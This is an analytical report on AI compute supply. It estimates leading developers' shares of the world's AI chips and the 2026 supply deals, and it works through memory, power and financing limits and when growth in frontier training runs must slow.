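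| Yearly growth of the developer's computing | Yearly growth needed in the run's fraction | Time to reach half, from 14% | Time to reach half, from a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 2.3× | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 2.5× | 2× | 1.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 3× | 1.7× | 2.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 4× | 1.25× | 5.6 years | 1.8 years |

The two starting points are the rough fractions for Astra and GPT-4.5, and all the figures assume that the length and utilisation of runs stay the same. Epoch AI's analysis used a growth rate of 2.2× a year for OpenAI's computing, based on the company's spending. At that rate, if the computing used in the largest run grows 5× a year, the fraction it takes rises by a factor of about 2.3 after one year and about 5 after two.

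Developers have since grown faster than that. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending grows 3× a year. The bottom rows of the table therefore describe recent years better than the top ones, and they suggest that the estimate of one to two years was cautious. But the world's stock of chips grows only about 2.5× a year, so a developer can quadruple its computing each year only by increasing its share of that stock. A developer that grows only as fast as the stock is in the second row and has less than two years, even from Astra's low starting point.

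These times apply to growth from the size of the latest run. Returning to the trend line through Grok 4 would first require a jump. A 90-day run of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 1.2 million H100e, or 70% of everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Huang says 400,000 chips are planned to follow the 100,000 that trained Astra. At 2.5 H100e each, they would come to about a million H100e, the amount Epoch AI expected at Abilene by November 2026. Running all of them for 90 days would yield 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the trend line reaches more than four times that by the middle of 2027. OpenAI could make up most of the difference by also running for longer or training in 8-bit arithmetic, but it can do each only once.

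## How much of the world's computing can one developer take?

During 2025, OpenAI's computing grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so its share of the world's AI computing rose. A developer whose share is rising can train larger models without taking chips from its other work. The share cannot rise forever, because other companies want the same chips.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing five leading American developers had at the end of 2025. Dividing its estimates by the 12 to 16 million H100e then in operation gives each developer's world share:

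| Developer | Computing, in millions of H100e | 90% interval | World share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.13 | – | 38–51% |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. The 51% is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that chips take two quarters to come into operation, but a delay that long would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. Adjusting for this lowers the combined share to about 47%.

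### From electrical power to H100e

None of the five developers publishes a full count of its chips. OpenAI has instead disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into computing:

1. Divide the power OpenAI added each year among NVIDIA's chip models, in proportion to the power needs of the chips NVIDIA had recently sold.
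2. Divide each model's power by what one chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. This is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200, a Blackwell chip.
3. Multiply the number of chips by their value in H100e, which is 1 for the H100 and 2.53 for the GB200.

One megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 1,210 H100s. As OpenAI added Blackwell chips in 2025, its computing grew about 4.5× while its power grew 3.2×.

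The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's figures cover only the computing equipment, as Epoch AI assumes. If they also cover cooling and other building systems, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's spending on cloud computing provides a second estimate. Dividing it by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the same method gives 506,000, compared with 384,000 from power, which would reduce OpenAI's growth in 2025 to 3.2×. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more, because turning a year's spending into the number of chips in use on one day requires more assumptions.

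The evidence for the other developers is weaker. The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 GW, a figure in a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than the rest of Anthropic's chips. For DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch AI starts from the parent company's chips and estimates what fraction the lab uses. It estimates that DeepMind uses 46% of Google's working chips, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%.

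### Renting and owning

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, but Anthropic rents nearly all its chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment but had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

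The size of a developer's training runs depends more on the chips it can use than on the chips it owns, since it can train on rented chips but not on chips that its parent company has rented to someone else. Renting also lets a developer increase its share of the world's computing quickly, without waiting for a factory to make new chips. But a developer can lose access to rented chips more easily. Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

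Some computing is hard to assign to a single developer. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. This may take up to 25% as many chips as OpenAI itself uses. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, and OpenAI probably couldn't move them to training anyway.

### Growth in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's computing grew 4.1× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the stock of chips grew a little under 3× a year. Epoch AI also has rougher estimates of the other developers' computing at the end of 2024. The shares below are of all chips sold, so they are lower than shares of the chips in operation:

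| Developer | Growth in 2025 | Share of chips sold, end of 2024 | Share of chips sold, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.5× | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 3.8× | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 5.7× | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Meta's AI lab | 4.0× | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 3.0× | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| All five | 4.2× | 21% | 31% |

The combined share grew about 1.4× in one year. The 2024 figures for Google and Meta are little more than guesses, and OpenAI's gain would be much smaller if it were estimated from spending. Anthropic's gain is larger than these uncertainties, although its 2024 figure is based on spending and its 2025 figure on power.

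### How long the headroom lasts

Epoch AI's example of two developers that start with 20% of the world's computing, and grow 4× a year while the stock grows 3×, works out as follows year by year:

| Years from start | World stock | Share of the two developers | Their share of that year's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 47% | 53% |
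| 4 | 8,100 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 84% | 95% |

The last column shows that trouble would start well before their share passed 80%. The two developers would need 71% of all new chips by the fourth year and nearly all of them by the fifth. Everyone else's computing would then grow by only 28% in a year, after more than doubling in each of the first two years.

The starting point of 20% is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18–24% of the chips operating at the end of 2025, based on the September estimates. The growth rates are less certain. If the world's stock grows 2.5× a year instead of 3×, in line with recent chip sales, the two developers reach 80% in about three years instead of nearly five. If their growth also slows to 3× a year, they take seven and a half years.

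### The *AI 2027* forecast

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a test of how well anyone can predict these shares. Dean projected that the stock would grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share 1.5× a year. He took OpenAI as the leader and expected its share to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027.

| | Forecast | Epoch AI's later estimates |
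|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| OpenAI's share, end of 2024 | 5% | 5.6% |
| Leader's share, late 2025 | 9% | 8.7% |

OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing grew about 1.6× in 2025, close to the 1.5× that the forecast assumed for the leading developer. The world's stock of AI chips grew faster than Dean expected, so OpenAI's computing grew 4.5× instead of the forecast 3.4×.

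The forecast also looks reasonable for 2026. Dean expected the leader to have an average of 14% of the world's computing between April 2026 and March 2027. If OpenAI's computing grows between 3× and 4× in 2026, and chip sales grow 2.5×, OpenAI will have 10–13% of all chips sold by the end of the year.

Other parts of the forecast have been less accurate. Dean expected xAI to keep all its chips and reach 12% of the world's computing by the end of 2027. It had about 3% at the end of 2025, and its parent company has since rented chips to competitors. He also assumed that the leader would spend about 40% of its computing on training runs, so he predicted a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, six times the middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Correctly predicting a developer's share of the world's computing is therefore not enough to predict the size of its largest run.

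### Who else needs the chips

Several groups of users keep any one developer well below 100%, though some are easier to outbid than others.

Google and Meta need many chips for recommender systems and other products unrelated to their most advanced models. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, these products used about 0.8 million H100e at Meta and 0.7 million at Google at the end of 2025, together roughly 10% of the world's operating chips. The companies are unlikely to give up this computing readily. Meta's advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, and the company credits better recommendations for much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching videos on Instagram.

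Chips in China are another part of the stock that American developers probably cannot use. *AI 2027* estimated that Chinese companies used about 14% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2024, including chips in Malaysia and Singapore. The share is probably falling. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts China's share of new AI computing below 10%, measured by electrical power. He thinks China could add chips much faster from 2028, but that its domestic chips will be less efficient.

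Cloud customers are a less strict limit, because a richer developer can outbid smaller customers when their contracts end. At the end of 2025, about 1.1 million H100e of Google's cloud computing went to uses other than DeepMind's models, but some of that was already going to Anthropic. Contracts typically last five years, according to SemiAnalysis, so many older chips will not be available soon. This has a limited effect because additions to the stock grow 2.5× a year. At that rate, chips more than two years old make up only about 16% of the stock.

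A developer must also share the world's computing with other frontier developers. Suppose that recommender systems and similar products keep 10% of it and China another 10%. Two developers dividing the remaining 80% equally would each have 40%, and four would each have 20%. Both figures are generous, since they leave nothing for smaller companies. OpenAI, at 11–15%, could roughly triple its share in the first case but would have little room to grow in the second. If its share grew 1.5× a year, it would reach 20% in about a year and 40% in two and a half to three years.

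### The supply deals of 2026

The strongest evidence that computing is becoming concentrated in fewer hands is what developers have agreed to buy. Anthropic's prospectus, which the company made public in October 2026, contains unusually detailed figures. Tom's Hardware lists the largest agreements:

| Supplier | Value | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (Google's TPU chips) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, starting from 2026 | Only if Broadcom defaults |
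| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |

Anthropic has not published a total for its commitments. Forlini counts $542–567 billion, while Tom's Hardware gets $782–807 billion by adding all the named deals, including some optional amounts. The prospectus does not list how many gigawatts the money buys, so we can't convert most of these deals directly into shares of the world's computing.

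One exception is Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 GW starting in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). At the efficiency of Google's existing chips, 3.5 GW would provide about 3.5 million H100e, or three times what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. But if chip sales grow 2.5× a year, the world will have about 134 million H100e by the end of 2027. Anthropic would need 8 million just to keep its 6% share, so even very large deals may do little more than keep up with the growth of the stock.

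The agreement with SpaceX is different because it moves chips from one frontier developer to another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the value at nearly $45 billion over three years. By October, further deals had raised the maximum value to $120.5 billion, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

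Patel says SpaceX charges $25–40 million a year per megawatt. At those prices, $3.1 billion a month would pay for roughly 0.9–1.5 GW, which could be 1.1–1.8 million H100e if most of the chips are Blackwells. That would be at least about as much as all the computing Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The estimate is rough. Anthropic could also lose these chips quickly, because SpaceX, too, can cancel with 90 days' notice.

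Anthropic can pay such prices because it earns a lot from each chip. Patel estimates that its annual revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing, which normally costs $10–15 million a year. Developers that earn less from their chips may do better by renting them out, as SpaceX has done. OpenAI is also expanding, and Brockman testified that it would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

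### Forces in the other direction

High prices may also stop the largest developers from taking all the world's computing. According to Patel, a smaller company can rent a rack of chips, run an open-weight model such as Kimi, which anyone can download, and earn more than it pays in rent. OpenAI and Anthropic have to outbid all such companies. Patel estimates that they would have to pay $25–50 million a year per megawatt to get 70% of the world's computing in 2028.

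Google and Meta can keep chips for themselves, and both are renting more. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. Meta signed deals in 2025 with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that may eventually cost it $7–8 billion a year. Patel says Meta and SpaceX are building data centres before they have a customer, so they can later decide whether to use the chips or rent them to the highest bidder.

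Safety restrictions could weaken the leaders too. A developer that cannot release its best model earns less from each chip, so it has less money to outbid others. Patel considers this one of the few things that might stop OpenAI and Anthropic from continuing to gain share.

### Shares up to 2028

Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the computing added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. He expects them to control most of the world's usable computing by the end of 2028 if the trend continues. His first two figures closely match the first two years of Epoch AI's example, although he measures additions in watts and Epoch AI in H100e.

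His conclusion for 2028 requires a further increase. With about 60% of the stock less than a year old, the two companies' share is roughly 40% of their old share plus 60% of the fraction of new chips they obtain. They had 14.7% of all chips sold by the end of 2025, which gives:

| End of year | Fraction of new chips obtained | Combined share of all chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 24% |
| 2027 | 45% | 37% |
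| 2028, if the fraction rises slightly | 50% | 45% |
| 2028, if it rises sharply | 75% | 60% |

To have more than half of the world's stock of AI chips by the end of 2028, they would need about 59% of that year's new chips. They could do this with a somewhat smaller share of the added power if they received the most efficient chips.

The estimates for 2026 and 2027 are more reliable than those for 2028, because Patel bases them largely on contracts the companies have already signed. Anthropic's accounts also support rapid growth in 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, compared with $2.3 billion a year earlier. Higher prices account for some of that increase.

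If OpenAI had half of the combined share, it would have 22–30% of the world's chips at the end of 2028, up from 8.7% three years earlier. Its share would have grown 1.4–1.5× a year and its computing 3.5–3.9× a year, still slower than the 5× a year trend in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that once developers' share of the world's computing stopped rising, their computing could keep growing 4× a year only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI chips and data centres every year.

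## Could the chip stock grow fast enough to keep up?

The growth gap would also close if chip production sped up. For training compute to keep growing 4× or 5× a year without longer runs or larger shares of the chip stock, the stock would have to grow that fast too, instead of about 2.5× a year.

### What faster growth would cost

Additions to the stock depend on how much buyers spend and how much computing a dollar buys:

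**growth in additions = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar**

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that AI chips become about 30% (1.3×) more cost-effective each year. Its newer analysis divided the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, and found that computing per dollar has grown faster, at 1.49× a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Computing per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

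The higher figure, 1.49×, fits the recent growth in sales. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5. But that figure covers only the chips, not the servers, networks and buildings around them. If those get cheaper more slowly, 1.3× may be a better guide to what total spending buys.

For the stock to grow 4× a year in the long run, additions have to grow 4× a year. If computing per dollar improves 1.3× a year, spending must grow 4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1× a year. If it improves 1.49× a year, spending must grow 4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7×. Even if it improved every year by 1.91×, as it did in 2025, spending would still have to more than double each year. Additions would have to grow even faster in the first year. By the earlier projection, 62% of the stock will be less than a year old at the end of 2026, so quadrupling the stock during 2027 would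 take 4.8 times 2026's additions.

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output. The table assumes that it is 1% in 2027 and that world output grows 3% a year after inflation:

| Growth of additions | Computing per dollar | Growth needed in spending | Spending passes 5% of world output | Spending passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
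| 2.5× | 1.49× | 1.7× | 2031 | 2032 |
| 2.5× | 1.3× | 1.9× | 2030 | 2031 |
| 4× | 1.49× | 2.7× | 2029 | 2030 |
| 4× | 1.3× | 3.1× | 2029 | 2030 |
| 5× | 1.3× | 3.8× | 2029 | 2029 |

If spending reaches 1% in 2026 instead, every date moves a year earlier. With 4× growth and the lower figure for computing per dollar, spending would reach 27% of world output in 2030, about as much as the world now invests in everything. The present 2.5× growth can't last long either, because spending would pass 10% of world output only one to two years later than it would with 4× growth.

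Cheaper chips could delay this a little. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300. Part of the difference is NVIDIA's profit margin. The comparison also favors Google's chips because it uses what Google pays its suppliers, not what an outside customer would pay. Even if every buyer could get the full 2.5×, it would be a one-time gain that replaced less than one year of tripled spending.

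### What happens if spending levels off

If additions had instead stayed at their 2025 level of 13 million H100e a year, the stock would grow from 20 million to 33 million in 2026, 46 million in 2027 and 59 million in 2028. Its annual growth would slow from about 1.7× to 1.4× and then 1.3×. Additions in 2026 have already risen well above that level, but the example shows how quickly the stock's growth would slow if they stopped rising.

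Flat spending is a milder case, because each dollar still buys more computing every year. Analysts' forecasts fall between flat spending and the recent boom. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast is then $1.1–1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. If additions follow that spending and computing per dollar grows 1.3× a year, the three cases compare as follows:

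| Growth of the stock | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions stay at their 2025 level | 1.7× | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Spending stays at its 2025 level | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Spending follows the consensus | 2.6× | 2.1× | 1.8× | 1.5× |

Under the analysts' forecasts, the growth gap would widen from 2 to 3.3 by 2029 if training compute were still growing 5× a year. Using 1.49× for computing per dollar raises the stock's growth that year only to 1.7×.

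But analysts have recently been too cautious. According to The Next Web (2026), the consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Forecasts for 2028 and 2029 could be just as far off.

Retired chips hardly affect the total while additions grow quickly, but they would also start to matter once that growth slowed. If chips last five years and additions stay at 13 million H100e a year, the stock stops growing at 65 million H100e, because each year's new chips only replace old ones.

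### The lead-time argument

Money is not the only constraint. Epoch AI's September 2025 prediction that longer lead times would slow the growth of computing starts from investors' caution. Nobody knows how much a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing would earn, so investors would rather expand tenfold, see what the resulting products bring in, and then decide whether to continue. Each of these steps takes longer than the one before:

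| What the developer has to wait for | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

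The estimate of about one extra year per tenfold increase in computing is based on these lead times. Epoch AI applied the estimate to OpenAI, whose computing hardware it valued at over $15 billion. If the value of that hardware grew 2.2× a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster to about 2035, because the delays at each step add up. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion over ten years is only 1.5× a year, or about 2× in computing if each dollar buys 1.3× as much every year.

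The calculation is for one developer, but factory capacity limits how many chips the whole industry can get. A developer in a hurry can outbid others for finished chips, but this doesn't increase the world's supply.

Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money to build, and governments could pay for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Robots might eventually speed up construction. If better tests could predict what a model will earn, investors might not need to wait for a finished product. Epoch AI accepted that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months, but still expected a slowdown.

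Events since then have been mixed. OpenAI's computing quadrupled in 2025, which makes it unlikely that a slowdown had already begun. Epoch AI, in its lead-time analysis, expected Meta's Hyperion cluster in late 2029 or 2030, but Meta now plans to have 3.7 million H100e there by January 2028. Chip factory schedules are getting shorter too, at least at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC announced another factory in Tainan in October 2026 and plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years later, although the planning must have begun before the announcement. TSMC has also brought forward production at its second Arizona factory, to the third quarter of 2027.

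Memory factories show less sign of speeding up. SK Hynix of South Korea, one of three companies that make about 90% of the world's main computer memory, is building a $13 billion plant that won't start operating until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

### Memory chips

Memory is the clearest shortage at the end of 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and sits next to the processor. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has already sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, its current generation of HBM. Samsung expects the shortage to get worse that year and continue in 2028. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030.

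Manufacturers make HBM on the same silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, so they can make more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) quotes a Samsung executive's estimate that HBM could rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. HBM's share would then grow about 1.5×, so AI chip production could grow 2.5× only if total memory production also rose or each chip needed less memory for its speed. The next generations of HBM will have larger chips with more layers, which take more factory capacity.

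The gains from switching production to AI are also limited. According to projections cited by Engadget, AI data centres already use about 70% of the world's DRAM. Taking all the rest from phones, laptops and cars would give them only 1.4 times as much as they use now. After that, their supply could grow only as fast as total DRAM production.

The shortage also makes spending a less reliable guide to the number of chips. JP Morgan expects DRAM prices to have risen fivefold between 2024 and the end of 2026, and Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was almost nine times that of a year earlier. Some of what data centre owners spend therefore raises memory makers' profits without adding computing power.

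High profits pay for new factories. Samsung plans to raise its capital spending by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г* (2026). But memory makers have reason to be cautious, since a factory ordered during a shortage may open during a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises this risk.

### Processors and packaging

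TSMC also expects a tighter market in 2027. The Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) describes how the company checks its customers' orders against their finances, data centre construction and the available electricity. TSMC says demand still exceeds supply after these checks. The supply of chipmaking equipment is also tight.

TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5–9% a year. AI chip production has been able to grow much faster because new generations of chips do more with the same silicon and AI chips have taken up a growing share of TSMC's advanced production. As with memory, that share cannot keep growing indefinitely. TSMC is now trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

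Packaging is the step that joins processors and memory into one AI chip, usually with a TSMC technology called CoWoS. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that demand for CoWoS remains strong and that TSMC promises enough capacity to meet it. Memory manufacturers make no such promise, so packaging probably limits chip production less than memory does for now.

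### Electricity

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would need roughly 20 GW at about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, an efficiency between those of the H100 and the GB200.

At the largest data centres, computing power grows about 1.4× a year faster than electrical power. If the same holds everywhere, a stock growing 4× a year needs 2.8× as much electricity each year. Starting from 20 GW at the end of 2025, it would need about 440 GW three years later, close to the average electricity consumption of the entire United States. A stock growing 2.5× a year would need about 107 GW, still a fivefold increase.

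The same problem arises on a smaller scale at single sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected in 2025 that the leading system of 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, the output of about nine large nuclear reactors. Power is already slowing some companies. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) lists data centre power and advanced chips as persistent bottlenecks.

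A shortage of finished data centres can reduce spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

### Finance

Until 2026, the big technology companies could pay for most of their data centres from the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

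Spending overtook the cash from operations on schedule, at least for the four largest companies. They spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year before, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, less than half of that shortfall.

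Companies can borrow or sell shares to spend more than they earn. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion in equity and that Meta is considering $95 billion. Investors were uneasy, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their results.

Outside funding can sustain spending growth for a while, but 4× growth in the chip stock would require far more outside funding. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects these companies to spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027 and to fall about $163 billion short of covering it. That implies about $1 trillion in operating cash flow. If spending then tripled in 2028 while cash flow grew 23%, they would have to raise roughly $2.3 trillion from investors in one year. By comparison, they issued $218 billion of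 investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

### Signs of faster supply

Some parts of the industry are already growing at the required speed. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped per quarter doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI.

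Third-quarter shipments were only about 2.5 times those of a year earlier. Doubling every quarter would have made them 16 times as large, so the jump probably reflects the arrival of new chips more than a lasting acceleration.

Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, intend to enable more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At the efficiency of Google's existing chips, that would be about 20 million H100e, as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5× a year, it would be only about 6% of the total at the end of 2028.

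SpaceX plans to raise its investment 3.2×, from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. The whole industry would have to raise its spending at that rate every year for the chip stock to grow 4× a year.

### Could AI pay for its own chips?

Epoch AI considers 4× growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. This might happen if AI became capable enough to do much of the work people do now. Each new chip would then add to the world's supply of labour, and companies could use the extra income to buy more chips. GATE, an economic model of AI development, implies that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch AI calls this prediction dubious.

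Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which gives the argument some support. But an AI company can grow by taking money that customers used to spend elsewhere, so its revenue may rise much faster than world output.

Faster economic growth would also help less than one might expect. If spending on AI grows 3.1× a year and world output grows 3%, spending rises from 1% to 10% of output in 2.1 years. That rise would take 2.7 years if output grew 30% a year, far faster than it ever has, and just over five years if output doubled every year.

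Faster growth would expand the chip stock more if it also made chips cheaper. If AI improved chip design and automated the building of factories and power plants, so that each year a dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing as the year before, the stock could grow 4× a year with spending rising only 1.6× a year. This assumes AI can speed up physical work as well as office work, and do so before developers run out of other ways to make training runs larger.

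Timing is also a problem. Factories have lead times of two to five years, so in 2026 and 2027 companies would have to order many of the ones needed for 2029, before AI had produced the growth to pay for them. TSMC is not expanding on that scale. Forecasts of its capital spending for 2027 range from $75 billion to $90 billion, only 1.2 to 1.5 times what it plans to spend in 2026.

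## When must training growth slow, on present numbers?

If the chip stock does not speed up, training growth has to slow once the annual share of the largest run reaches its ceiling. That share is the product of three quantities, each with its own limit:

**annual share = world share × fraction of the developer's chips in the run × duration in years**

In mid-2025 xAI had about 3% of the world's AI chips. If Grok 4 trained for 90 days, it used roughly half of xAI's chips, so its share of the world's annual chip time was 3% × 50% × 0.25, or a little under 0.4%. This has to agree with the share calculated from FLOP, because the number of chips Grok 4 used comes from the same FLOP estimate.

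Spending gives a more independent check. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About half of its computing went to R&D that year, and final training runs took about a tenth of its R&D spending in 2024. Multiplying these shares gives 0.5–0.75% of the world's chips for all final runs. This needs no adjustment for how long the runs lasted, because the spending covers a whole year. GPT-4.5 accounted for nearly four fifths of the money spent on final runs, so the largest run alone would be about 0.4–0.6%. The FLOP method gave 0.4–0.8% for Grok-3 and Grok 4. The inputs to the spending estimate come from different years, so the agreement only confirms the order of magnitude.

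### One scenario in full

Suppose the largest developer can get 30% of the world's chips, give 30% of those to one run, and keep the run going for nine months. The first figure is the top of the range calculated earlier for OpenAI at the end of 2028. The second is about the share GPT-4.5 used, and the third is close to the longest run worth doing. One run could then use at most 30% × 30% × 0.75, or about 6.8%, of what the world's chips can compute in a year. That share was 0.4% in mid-2025, so it can grow 17-fold.

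If training compute grows 5× a year and the stock 2.5×, the share doubles every year and reaches the ceiling in 4.1 years:

| Middle of the year | Largest run | Stock, in millions of H100e | Annual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 13 | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 32 | 0.8% |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 79 | 1.6% |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 197 | 3.2% |
| 2029 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 492 | 6.4% |
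| 2030 | 8.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1,230 | 6.8% |

In the last row, the ceiling limits the run to about half of the 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP that the old trend would have reached. The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

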